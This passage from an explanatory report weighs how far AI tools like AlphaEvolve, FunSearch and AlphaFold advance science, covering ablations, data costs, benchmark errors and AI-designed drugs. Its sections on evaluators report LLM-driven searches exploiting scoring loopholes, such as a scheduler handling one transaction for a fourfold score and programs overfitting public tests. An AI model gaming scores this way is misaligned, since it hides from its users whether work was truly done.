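| Planning the flow of power in electricity grids | A neural network found workable solutions over 88% of the time, up from 14% |
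| Predicting the risk of natural disasters | 5% higher accuracy across 20 categories |
| Simulating molecules on a quantum computer | Circuits with a tenth of the error of the previous ones |
| Storing data in Google's Spanner database | 20% less extra writing to storage |
| Planning delivery routes for FM Logistic | 10.4% more efficient routes |

The DNA result is probably the most directly useful to science, because PacBio, which makes sequencing machines, says its instruments are meaningfully more accurate as a result. The more dramatic-sounding figure for electricity grids measures how often one neural network finds a workable solution, not the power or money a grid operator saves. The delivery company saves over 15,000 kilometres a year, or about 41 a day.

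As with AlphaDev's 70 per cent, the size of each gain depends on the baseline, which the announcement describes in little detail. The announcement also lists only successes, so it can't show how often AlphaEvolve helps. There is at least some demand from customers. Google made the system available to all its cloud customers in July 2026, according to *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* (Beyer, 2026).

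### Why everything depends on the evaluator

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve can tolerate an unreliable LLM because the evaluator rejects its mistakes. But if the evaluator has a flaw, the search tends to find programs that exploit it. The first problem Georgiev's team attempted involved calculating the area under a curve, which their evaluator could only approximate. AlphaEvolve kept producing wildly irregular curves that made the approximation fail, and so got impossibly high scores.

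The same thing happened to other users. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. AlphaEvolve cannot change the evaluator, but some of its programs got high scores by returning a kind of data that the evaluator was not written to handle. Many users also realised only after seeing the first results that they had not defined their problem precisely enough. The developers therefore added a short trial run and a separate AI that looks for known loopholes before an expensive search begins.

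An evaluator also needs to reward partial progress. In the sphere problem, it added up how much the 593 spheres overlapped, so the search could reduce the overlap gradually until almost none was left. A yes-or-no check of whether all the spheres fitted would not have distinguished near misses from bad attempts. Romera-Paredes and colleagues did not think FunSearch was suited to proving theorems, because it is unclear how to score a proof that is only partly right.

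Where mistakes are dangerous, the evaluator can take a lot of work. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to speed up software that calculates with encrypted data without decrypting it. For one type of encryption, the evaluator encrypted random inputs, ran the new code, decrypted the output and compared it with the right answer. It also required a standard level of security before it measured the speed on Google's own chips. Within 24 hours, AlphaEvolve cut the time for a central operation from 10 to 4 milliseconds. A programmer still has to review the code before anyone uses it, because no one has a reliable way to prove automatically that the old and new versions do the same thing.

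Even a perfect evaluator can only score the candidates it receives. AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions proves that at least 593 can fit, but it doesn't rule out 594. The best proven upper limit is 868, and lowering it would take a mathematical argument about every possible arrangement.

Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that tasks that require manual experiments are outside AlphaEvolve's scope. The main obstacle is the number of candidates. AlphaEvolve needs far fewer than FunSearch did, but it still needs thousands. If each one took a week in a laboratory, testing 1,000 one after another would take about 19 years.

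## Which part of FunSearch and AlphaEvolve produces the results

FunSearch's and AlphaEvolve's results could come mainly from the LLM, the evolutionary search, the evaluator or the person who turned the problem into something a computer can score. If they come mainly from the LLM, the two systems are poor evidence that science can advance without general-purpose AI. If they come mainly from the search or the person, a much weaker model might work just as well.

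Researchers try to separate such causes with ablations, in which they remove or replace one part of a system and measure how the results change. Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran ablations on FunSearch and concluded that every part mattered. AlphaEvolve's code is private, so most of the later evidence comes from similar open-source systems.

### Repeated requests instead of evolution

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, replaced the evolutionary search with two simpler procedures. Random sampling sends the LLM the same request about 2,000 times and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling requests programs in batches of 20. From the second batch on, each request includes three programs from the previous batch, picked at random from those that ran without errors, along with their scores. After ten batches it starts afresh, up to six times.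 Neither procedure selects programs by score until the end, when it picks the best one.

The researchers tried both on nine mathematical problems from AlphaEvolve's original paper, with a budget of $20 in LLM fees per method per problem. They also ran ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system, on the same budget. All three methods used Google's Gemini 2.5 models and the same instructions, which contained very few hints. AlphaEvolve's published results are a rougher comparison because its developers probably spent more and gave it more expert guidance.

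| Problem (and whether a higher or lower number is better) | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Random sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower) | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
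| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Spreading 16 points evenly (lower) | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn's triangle problem (higher) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions (higher) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Packing 26 circles in a square (higher) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

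Random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Random sampling matched or beat AlphaEvolve on two of the nine, ShinkaEvolve did so on three, and sequential sampling on four. In separate tests, both sampling baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten difficult optimisation problems, and sequential sampling beat a specialised evolutionary system in six of ten machine-learning competitions.

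AlphaEvolve still beat both baselines on five of the nine mathematical problems, with a very large lead on the spheres. The study cannot show whether that lead came from AlphaEvolve's search, its budget or its users' knowledge. ShinkaEvolve also had only one run per problem because the runs were expensive, although one of its developers helped with them and the researchers adjusted the settings in its favour.

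A single run can be misleading. *Evolution or Illusion* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared three evolutionary strategies on five tasks, using the same small LLM and running each strategy 40 times per task, for 200 steps per run. On a task about sending data between computers cheaply, the strategy that ranked last on one run ranked first on the best of 40. A bigger budget might therefore also change the ranking of ShinkaEvolve and the baselines. Gideoni and colleagues expect their findings to hold at larger budgets. They cite later work by Tsoukalas and colleagues, who spent hundreds of dollars per experiment and found that a very simple system could compete with AlphaEvolve at finding proofs.

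### How the framing limits the answer

The uncertainty inequality concerns a function *f* and its Fourier transform *f̂*, which describes *f* as a mixture of waves. Let *A*(*f*) be the smallest distance from zero beyond which *f* is never negative. For a certain class of functions, mathematicians have proved that

*A*(*f*) × *A*(*f̂*) ≥ *C*

where *C* is a positive constant. Nobody knows its exact value, but *C* can't be larger than the product for any function in the class. Each function that someone tries therefore gives an upper limit on *C*, and the aim is to find a function with a small product.

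No program can search all possible functions, so a person first has to choose a family of them. In 2017 three mathematicians combined four standard polynomials, multiplied the result by a bell curve and obtained a limit of 0.3523. AlphaEvolve searched the same family, where it had only three numbers to choose, and reached 0.3521. ShinkaEvolve and both baselines got the same result. *The FM Agent* (2025) describes another evolutionary system that improved on AlphaEvolve's value only in the eleventh decimal place, so there was probably almost no room for further improvement within that family.

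Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight polynomials instead of four, and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482. The better formulation lowered the limit by 0.0039, about 20 times the 0.0002 that better search had already gained.

Even 0.3482 was not a record, because mathematicians had already reached 0.3283 with a different family of functions. When Georgiev and colleagues told AlphaEvolve to use that family, it reached 0.3216. Three mathematicians have obtained a limit of 0.3102 in unpublished work, which suggests that the best function may be of a kind that AlphaEvolve's formulation could not express well.

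A worse formulation has the opposite effect. In good solutions to the circle-packing problem, the largest circles have a radius of about 0.13. When Gideoni's team capped the radius at 0.1, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached the same total of 2.514, well below the usual 2.636. A method still has to search the family for good values, but on these problems several methods could do that, and the choice of family determined how good the answer could be.

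Hints in the instructions also matter. ShinkaEvolve's standard instructions for packing circles include the best known total, advice on where to put the larger circles and the name of a useful piece of software. It found its best packing in all three runs with these hints, but in only one of three with minimal instructions. The same hints made both baselines slightly worse, perhaps because ShinkaEvolve's developers had written them to correct its particular mistakes.

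The starting program can also account for much of a success. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) reports breaking ten records for $27.72 with about 400 lines of code and Claude Fable 5.1, a general-purpose model from Anthropic. Sander's results show that the simple starting solver had broken all ten before the LLM proposed anything. The LLM's changes then raised the combined total for the 12 packings in the test by about 1 per cent.

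### What happens during a search

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded every program from 121 runs of four evolutionary systems, using five LLMs on 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming. In a typical run, about 30 per cent of the lines the LLM added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier. The LLM mostly adjusted numbers, although changes to an algorithm's structure were more likely to raise the score.

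Ordinary software can adjust numbers too. The researchers took programs from the middle of evolutionary runs on mathematical problems, had an LLM pick out the adjustable numbers once, and then tuned them with Bayesian optimisation, a standard method for choosing settings. With 24 trials per program, this matched or beat the run's final result in 13 of 15 cases. On one geometry problem, the run reached a score of 0.521 after 100 steps, while a tuned program from earlier in the run reached 0.886. The LLM's most useful contribution in these runs was probably the program structure it wrote early on.

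Pelleriti and colleagues also took 36 requests that had led to a new best score in a run and sent each one to the LLM ten more times. The LLM almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically recovered about 76 per cent of the original score, so the breakthroughs did not depend entirely on one lucky reply. However, each request included earlier programs that the search had chosen, so this doesn't show that the LLM could have done as well without the search.

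*The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) tested a more elaborate way of directing an LLM. An LLM agent has to state a hypothesis, predict a result, write code, test it and explain any difference from the prediction. If progress stalls, a second agent suggests a new way to look at the problem. The system wrote an algorithm for finding the short DNA patterns that certain proteins bind to. The algorithm ran 11 times as fast as a standard program and scored 0.842 on average, compared with the program's 0.803, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

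Smith then compared ten versions of the system with a baseline that drew separate answers from the same LLM and kept the best. Seven failed to beat the baseline. The full system did worse than the baseline and used seven to eight times as much text, which is what LLM companies charge for. The best version gave the LLM only the problem, the required format and its previous attempt. On separate genetic data, the best program from the loops and the best from the baseline scored within 0.002 of each other.

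Smith concludes that the LLM was drawing on what it had learned in training, and that selection and recombination were the useful additions. Smith preregistered the comparison, which makes the result more credible, but the comparison covers only one problem. The result is also stronger evidence against imitating the scientific method than against evolution, and Smith regards it as support for AlphaEvolve's design.

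### When a better search helps

Some experiments have found large benefits from building on earlier attempts. In *Lineage Is Memory*, Yang and Shi (2026) had an LLM revise written instructions or short programs in 1,750 runs. On seven main tasks, accuracy averaged 24 percentage points higher when the LLM built on the best version so far than when it went back to the original each time. They also tried a larger LLM on three tasks, and it made no clear difference.

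Most of these tasks involved rules that the LLM could learn only from its mistakes over several attempts, such as the names a company uses for its customer-service queues. But an LLM may already know many of the methods that help with a famous geometry problem, which would leave less for evolution to add.

Evolution may also matter more when the LLM is weak. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), a small LLM had 64 attempts per run to write rules for dividing up a mobile network. Repeated prompting gained little after the first few attempts, while all three evolutionary versions kept improving. In *CodeEvolve* (2025), an evolutionary system with a small open model beat AlphaEvolve's packing of 32 circles, but simpler versions of the system with the same model did not. Gideoni's baselines used the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which might explain why they needed evolution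 less, though the tasks also differed.

The clearest recent gain came from giving the LLM more freedom within the search. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan et al., 2026) puts an LLM agent in charge of each island of programs. Before the agent submits a program for official scoring, it can design and run its own experiments, such as inventing test cases to find where the program does badly. The paper compares this system with an otherwise identical one without experiments, and with OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve.

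The experiments compared AgenticEvolve with other systems using three cheap LLMs on two tasks, packing items into bins and scheduling jobs on machines, with five runs for each combination. AgenticEvolve had the best average result with every LLM on both tasks, including on test cases not used in the search. It matched the other systems' final quality with far fewer official evaluations, at a comparable cost. On 12 problems of recovering a scientific equation from data, it found the correct form more often than the other methods tested.

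This is good evidence that the search procedure can matter, because the version without experiments had the same LLM, evaluator and framing. But the gain came from letting the LLM choose what to investigate, so it was partly due to the LLM. That change also made the system more of an agent than FunSearch was.

### What the evaluator contributes

All these systems need an evaluator, including the simple baselines, which use one to pick the best of their programs. In an evolutionary search, the evaluator also determines which programs the LLM learns from. *DeltaEvolve* (2026) reports that replacing the best programs in the LLM's instructions with random ones made performance collapse, while hiding the scores from the LLM had much less effect. Sequential sampling did well with randomly chosen programs, so how much they hurt performance probably depends on the task or the LLM.

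An evaluator can also reward the wrong thing. In one task used by Oved and colleagues, programs had to schedule 100 database transactions as quickly as possible, but the evaluator did not check that they had scheduled all of them. The winning program scheduled only one and scored about four times as high as any previous result. The strategy that produced this program found the loophole in only two of its 40 runs, so someone who ran the strategy once would probably have missed it.

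Even without such a loophole, a program can fit the tests too closely. In the competitive programming tasks that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, the search used public tests and the contest's judges used hidden ones. Two of the four systems overfitted to the public tests on at least 30 per cent of the problems checked.

### How strong the LLM has to be

FunSearch did not need an especially strong LLM. Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose a fast model over a better one because they needed to generate many programs. They found that the choice of LLM made little difference as long as it had learned from enough code. Georgiev and colleagues reproduce a comparison of the two systems, according to which FunSearch gained nothing from larger models but AlphaEvolve benefits from the best ones. A strong model may have more opportunity to help in AlphaEvolve, which can rewrite whole files, than in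 FunSearch, which rewrites a single short function.

Georgiev's team also ran AlphaEvolve with a strong LLM and with a much smaller one, which cost about a fifteenth as much per unit of input and a thirtieth as much per unit of output. On the first autocorrelation inequality, the small LLM needed about twice as many calls but still beat the published record for a few dollars. If the calls were similar in length, the small LLM cost roughly a seventh to a fifteenth as much overall as the strong one.

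On the harder problem of Nikodym sets, the small LLM could not produce the most elaborate constructions. The team suspects that a strong model matters more when a problem needs deeper mathematical insight. But a mixture of strong and cheap models sometimes did better than strong models alone, perhaps because the cheap ones added variety.

### The consequence for the tool-AI argument

A general-purpose model wrote the programs in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. Without that model, each system would be genetic programming or a conventional search, which can still set records but takes more work to adapt to each new problem. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are therefore not evidence that science can advance with narrow systems alone. Restricting general-purpose models could mean losing results like these.

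The best reply is that small or existing models may be enough. FunSearch used a model from 2023, and the LLMs in the AgenticEvolve experiments cost 60 cents or less per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). A ban on more powerful models would leave all of these available. This reply fits Aguirre's position, because he counts such models as tool AI if people control them, but it does not support the stronger claim that narrow systems are enough.

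The result on Nikodym sets shows that the reply has limits. If harder problems need stronger models, a cap on model strength would also limit what hybrid systems can discover. These studies can't show how much a cap would hold science back, because most of them used small budgets and problems to which people already had good answers.

The importance of framing partly supports the case for tools. On the uncertainty inequality, people made the largest improvements by choosing a better family of functions, so an expert with a modest model may achieve more than a stronger model with a poor formulation. But this also gives developers a reason to automate the choice. Gideoni and colleagues recommend work on systems that can change the parts of the set-up that people now fix in advance. Such systems would probably need broader knowledge than current ones and would leave fewer decisions to people.

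## What the successful problems had in common, and how much of science is like them

Before any of the seven systems started work, people had turned its problem into something a computer could score. Each problem also had a clear target, a large body of clean data or a reliable simulator, and an easy way to check answers. How far narrow AI can advance science depends largely on how many other problems have these features or could acquire them.

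### The three conditions

Demis Hassabis gives a similar list in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026). He looks for problems with far too many possible solutions to try one by one. An average protein, for example, could in principle take about 10<sup>300</sup> shapes. He also wants a clear objective to maximise or minimise, and either enough data to learn which solutions are plausible or a simulator that can generate more, ideally both. Among the problems that meet these criteria, Google DeepMind prefers those whose solution would open up new branches of research.

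Hassabis doesn't list easy checking as its own condition, presumably because a computer can check any answer against a clear objective. But the objective a computer can calculate is sometimes only a stand-in for what scientists want, so the table lists clear objectives and easy checking separately.

| System | Clear target | Data or simulator | Cheap check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Match the structure found by experiment | Protein Data Bank and billions of sequences | Only for proteins that laboratories have solved |
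| GNoME | Energy on or below the convex hull | 69,000 calculated crystals, then DFT | For the energy, but not for whether a laboratory can make the crystal |
| GraphCast | Smallest forecast error | 39 years of reanalysed weather | Yes, within ten days |
| AlphaTensor | Fewest multiplications | The rules of the game | Yes, by exact arithmetic |
| AlphaDev | Correct sorting with short or fast code | A processor that runs the code | Yes, with test lists |
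| FunSearch | The user's score | An LLM trained on code, and an evaluator | Yes, in minutes |
| AlphaEvolve | One or more scores from the user | Stronger LLMs, and an evaluator | Usually, in minutes or hours |

The headline claims had problems mostly where a condition was only partly met. GNoME's check missed disorder, and GraphCast's data contained no weather as extreme as the records set later. The four systems that search for algorithms and constructions had the best checks.

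### What AlphaFold's data cost

Hassabis says that laboratories had solved about 150,000 structures when his team built AlphaFold, and that this was "just about enough data". Hill and Stein put the number of unique public protein structures at about 130,000 and the cost of solving one at $100,000 or more. The total is therefore roughly

130,000 × $100,000 = $13 billion.

Spread over the 200 million predictions in AlphaFold's database, that is about $65 per prediction.

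The $100,000 is an assumed average. RCSB PDB (2016), the US organisation that helps run the Protein Data Bank, estimated that replacing one entry would cost between $50,000 and more than $250,000. The total could therefore be between $6.5 billion and more than $32 billion. A few structures cost far more. Pacific Standard's *Protein Data Bank Deposits Are Life's Building Blocks* mentions $1 million to $2 million for complicated ones.

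The $13 billion estimate is too high in one respect, because AlphaFold 2 learned only from structures released by April 2018 and the 130,000 structures include later ones. But the estimate covers only the cost of solving the structures again, so it excludes the decades scientists spent inventing the methods. It may not fully count projects that ended without a structure. It also omits the billions of protein sequences that AlphaFold searches, the staff who kept the archive consistent, and the CASP contests that gave the field an agreed test.

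Governments and charities, rather than DeepMind, had funded nearly all the protein structures, which biologists had solved for their own research. A field without such an archive would need the money and time to create one before it could try to build its own AlphaFold.

### Fields that lack data or an agreed target

Hassabis thinks that "a lot of problems" fit his description, and names fusion, weather, materials and mathematics. None of the research discussed here counts how many do. The best indirect evidence is a survey of where scientists already use AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to recognise AI methods from a paper's title and abstract. They applied it to 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology.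 Only 0.75 per cent of the papers used AI, but that is an average over 45 years, and the share has risen at least tenfold in every field.

The researchers then placed the papers in a mathematical space where similar papers lie close together, and measured how widely they spread. AI papers were 4.63 per cent less spread out than other papers. Data availability seemed to explain much of this clustering, whereas a topic's popularity and funding hardly mattered. Scientists have therefore tended to use AI where data were already plentiful. However, the difference in spread is small, and the survey's definition of AI includes statistical methods much older than AlphaFold.

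Cell biology shows what can go wrong even when data are available. For more than 20 years, Hassabis has wanted to build a "virtual cell", a simulation good enough to replace many laboratory experiments. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, held a contest on one part of this problem. Teams had to predict how a cell's gene activity changes when researchers turn down a particular gene. For the contest, the institute turned down 300 genes, one at a time, and measured about 300,000 human stem cells. More than 1,200 teams submitted results.

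According to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, the models did not consistently beat naive baselines. Almost all did worse than the baseline on the average error across all genes, one of the three measures. The contest did not penalise scores below that baseline, so the leading teams concentrated on the other two measures. One of those measures rewarded teams for exaggerating every predicted change. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025), a blog post written during the contest, reports that suitably transformed random data sometimes outscored the top models.

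Other tests have also gone badly. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven neural-network models with deliberately simple methods, and none did better. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* cites newer benchmarks that use measures on which such models beat simple methods, and describes the question as open.

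Protein structure was an easier target than a cell's response, because a folded protein has a main shape and the distance between a predicted atom and the real one is an obvious measure of error. A cell's response involves thousands of genes, many of the measurements are noisy, and biologists have not agreed which errors matter most. More data would help with the noise, but biologists would still have to decide what counts as a good prediction.

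Some fields cannot produce much more data. Political scientists who want to predict civil wars have only the wars that have happened. Other parts of science have no score to optimise. For example, nobody has an evaluator for whether a scientist is asking the right question, which Hassabis calls "the hardest part of science".

### Why the announced successes are a biased sample

Google DeepMind chose problems that suited its methods, so its successes are weak evidence of how likely AI is to solve a problem chosen only for its importance. Reviews of less famous work are a better guide to how often claims about AI in science turn out to be right.

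McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, examined attempts to solve partial differential equations faster with machine learning. These equations describe how quantities such as pressure and velocity vary in space and time. They looked for every article that used machine learning on equations related to fluids and compared its speed with that of a standard method. Of the 82 they found, 76 reported that machine learning did better and four that it did worse. Of those 76, 60 (79 per cent) compared it with a weak baseline.

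The faulty articles often compared a rough answer from a neural network with a precise answer from a standard solver. Standard solvers can give rough answers too, and much faster than precise ones. If a solver works on a flat grid and we make the grid eight times coarser in each direction, it has 64 times fewer points to update and can usually take time steps eight times as long, so it runs about 500 times faster. A comparison that ignored accuracy would therefore show a 500-fold speedup without any neural network. Other articles compared the network with a standard method that was slow for the problem.

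McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with a stronger baseline, and the standard method won seven. They also found that the articles whose comparisons they judged fair tended to report smaller gains. When they were unsure, they treated a comparison as fair. The count of 76 wins to four losses is one sign that researchers often leave failures unpublished.

Another common error is leakage, where a model's training or inputs include information it would not have in real use, making its test scores too high. In one case, a model predicted which patients had high blood pressure partly from whether they took drugs for it. In another, researchers tested a model on tissue images from patients whose other images were in its training data. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews that had found leakage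 in 294 papers across 17 fields. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These totals cannot give an error rate for science as a whole, because they come from fields where someone looked for errors. Leakage means that a paper's test did not support its claim, though the claim may still be true.

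Kapoor and Narayanan studied the prediction of civil wars in detail. Four papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex machine-learning models predicted them much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. All four papers had leakage, and when Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantially better than logistic regression.

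The seven systems mostly avoided these problems, although AlphaFold 3's benchmark was a partial exception. But few scientific models are tested as carefully as AlphaFold was in CASP, so its reliability is a poor guide to theirs.

A more serious failure affected the evidence on whether AI makes researchers more productive. In November 2024 a doctoral student in economics at MIT posted a paper about an AI tool for discovering materials at a US company with more than 1,000 researchers. The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted* reports that the paper claimed teams with the tool discovered 44 per cent more materials and produced 39 per cent more patents and 17 per cent more product innovations. Economists and others who study AI in science discussed the paper widely, although no journal had published it.

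In *Assuring an accurate research record* (May 2025), MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked for the paper to be withdrawn but, citing student privacy law, did not disclose the outcome of its review. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, who were thanked in the paper, said that nobody should rely on its findings. This removes what had looked like unusually direct evidence that such tools succeed in companies, though it doesn't show that they fail. Hill and Stein describe the remaining evidence on how AI changes research as scant.

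### Building the missing datasets

Defenders of narrow AI can reply that the conditions are not fixed. The Protein Data Bank exists because biologists decided to share their structures, and ECMWF chose to produce its reanalysis of past weather. If a field lacks data or a simulator, people can collect the data or build the simulator.

OpenBind, a British project, is trying to produce this kind of data for drug discovery. It is led by Diamond Light Source, which runs the UK's national synchrotron (a machine that produces intense X-rays). In *OpenBind's first data and model release marks a milestone*, Diamond blames AI's "muted" impact on drug discovery mainly on a shortage of reliable data about how molecules bind to proteins. OpenBind plans to produce more than 500,000 structures of proteins with molecules attached in five years. According to the University of Oxford, 25,000 were available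 when the project began. At $100,000 each, the new structures would cost $50 billion, so the plan depends on automation, and presumably on further structures of a familiar protein being much cheaper than the first.

The first release came in May 2026. The University of Leeds' *OpenBind's First Public Release* (2026) reports that it contained 925 examples of binding, from 699 compounds, with measurements of binding strength for 601 of them. Labmate Online's *OpenBind releases first open AI-ready dataset to accelerate drug discovery* reports 800 measurements in seven months, and says that datasets of this size often used to take several years. At that pace, OpenBind would have about 7,000 measurements after five years, and it would have to work about 70 times faster to reach its goal. It will probably speed up, since the first release was partly a trial of the equipment and software.

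The Arc Institute has also produced new data and changed the scoring for its second contest, described in *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026). It reduced the activity of genes in six types of cell, and competitors had to predict the effects after seeing only how those cells behave when left alone. That is closer to what biologists need, because many diseased or rare cells are hard to experiment on. The final ranking combines six measures, so a team gains less by exploiting any one of them. Arc wrote that it would be "pleasantly surprised" if anyone in 2026 matched AlphaFold's success.

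These projects make the reply credible for fields where machines can repeat an experiment thousands of times. It is weaker where each result takes years or researchers cannot repeat the event. To build a simulator, someone must also already understand the process well enough to calculate it.

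## From a good prediction to a medicine: what narrow tools do not speed up

Better data on how molecules bind to proteins, which OpenBind is collecting, should help chemists find compounds worth testing in people. But that testing takes up most of the time in drug development, and AI has changed it much less.

### From a target to an approved drug

A drug project usually begins with a target, most often a protein that seems to contribute to a disease. Chemists look for a compound that acts on the target, then alter it until it is potent and seems safe enough to try. *AI Meets IPF*, from Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI, puts the industry average at two and a half to four years from starting a project to choosing a candidate. Safety tests in animals typically take about another year.

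Trials in people come in three phases. Phase 1 tests safety and dosage, usually in a few dozen healthy volunteers. Phase 2 gives the drug to patients and provides the first real evidence of whether it works. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, and regulators then decide whether to approve it. BIO, the trade group of the US biotechnology industry, published these averages for 2011 to 2020:

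| Stage | Average time | Share of drugs that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | 91% |

These stages add up to 10.5 years. With three years to find a candidate and one for animal tests, the whole process takes about 14.5 years. Only about 8 per cent of the drugs that enter Phase 1 reach the market.

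A tool that saved a tenth of that time, about 17 months, would make the whole process only about 11 per cent faster. Working out the shape of the target is only part of the three-year search for a candidate. Even if AI made the whole search instant, the project would still take 11.5 years.

### Better candidates matter more than faster ones

AI could help much more by raising the share of drugs that succeed in trials. Of every 100 drugs that enter Phase 1, 52 go on to Phase 2, 15 to Phase 3, and about 8 win approval. If better choices doubled the Phase 2 success rate from 29 to 58 per cent, 30 drugs would reach Phase 3 and about 16 would win approval. Twice as many drugs would reach patients, though no sooner. Companies would need more Phase 3 trials in total, but only half as many Phase 1 and Phase 2 trials for each approved drug.

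Whether narrow tools can produce this gain depends on why drugs fail. A drug can fail because the molecule is poor, for example if it damages the liver or never reaches the diseased tissue. It can also fail because the target was wrong, so that the drug works as intended but patients get no better. Tools that predict structure, binding and toxicity help mainly with the molecule. A wrong target usually shows up in phase 2, and AlphaFold does not predict whether blocking a protein will help a patient. That may be one reason early drug research showed no clear rise after AlphaFold's release.

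### Rentosertib, the most advanced example

Insilico used AI to choose both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs. *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, from Peking Union Medical College Hospital, the Beijing hospital that led the drug's trial, reports that patients survive for an average of three to four years after diagnosis. Existing drugs only slow their decline.

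One AI system analysed data on gene activity and picked out TNIK, a protein that promotes scarring. Another generated molecules to fit TNIK's binding pocket. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took about 18 months to get from discovering the target to naming a drug candidate, and that a Phase 1 trial in 78 healthy volunteers supported the drug's safety. Earlier targets for the disease had failed to produce effective treatments, so choosing a new one tested the method.

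The Phase 2a trial enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites in China. The researchers randomly assigned them to a placebo or one of three regimens (30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day) for 12 weeks, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting which treatment. Patients could continue their usual medication. Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath, rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the 60 mg group and fell by an average of 20.3 mL in the placebo group, according to BiopharmaTrend. Drug Discovery and Development reports that serious side effects from treatment were uncommon, and that the side effects that most often made patients stop treatment were liver problems and diarrhoea.

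A gap of nearly 119 mL is encouraging, especially as the benefit tended to rise with the dose. But each group had only about 18 patients, so chance could greatly affect the result. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the trial's purpose as testing safety and tolerability, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years.

The Phase 3 trial should settle the question. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that doctors had given the first patient a dose, and called the trial the first Phase 3 test of a drug from generative AI. 金融界 (2026), a Chinese financial news site, reports that the trial will enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China and treat them for 52 weeks. The trial's main measure is the yearly decline in forced vital capacity, and researchers will also record how long it takes for the disease to get worse.

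Rentosertib's timeline shows how little a faster search for a candidate can shorten drug development overall. Insilico chose the molecule in early 2021 after an 18-month search, so work on the target began around mid-2019. The lead investigator of the Phase 3 trial expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well, which means 2029 or 2030, for a total of 10 or 11 years. If the search had taken the industry's usual two and a half to four years, the total would have been one to two and a half years longer. That time matters to people with a disease this deadly, but stages that AI did not shorten much account for most of the decade.

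### How AI-discovered drugs fare in trials

Transformer, a publication about AI, noted in mid-2026 that no drug labelled as AI-discovered had yet reached the market. In the best-known count of trial results, published in 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of the 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed Phase 1 by the end of 2023 succeeded, or 88 per cent. In Phase 2, four out of ten succeeded.

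The Phase 1 rate is well above the industry's 52 per cent, which fits the idea that AI helps chemists design molecules with better drug-like properties. The Phase 2 rate is closer to the usual one, and with only ten molecules the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. These figures don't yet show whether AI improves the choice of target. The Phase 1 comparison isn't perfectly fair, because a small company with one or two drugs has strong reasons to continue with a molecule that a large company would drop.

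Isomorphic Labs, the company most closely connected to AlphaFold, has signed partnerships with large drug companies, including Eli Lilly and Novartis, but it has been slower to reach patients than its founder and chief executive, Demis Hassabis, hoped. In January 2025 he hoped for a first trial by the end of that year, and he later moved the target to the end of 2026. First trials mainly test safety, so evidence on whether Isomorphic's designs help patients is years away. For now, the evidence for its drug-design model, IsoDDE, comes from benchmarks.

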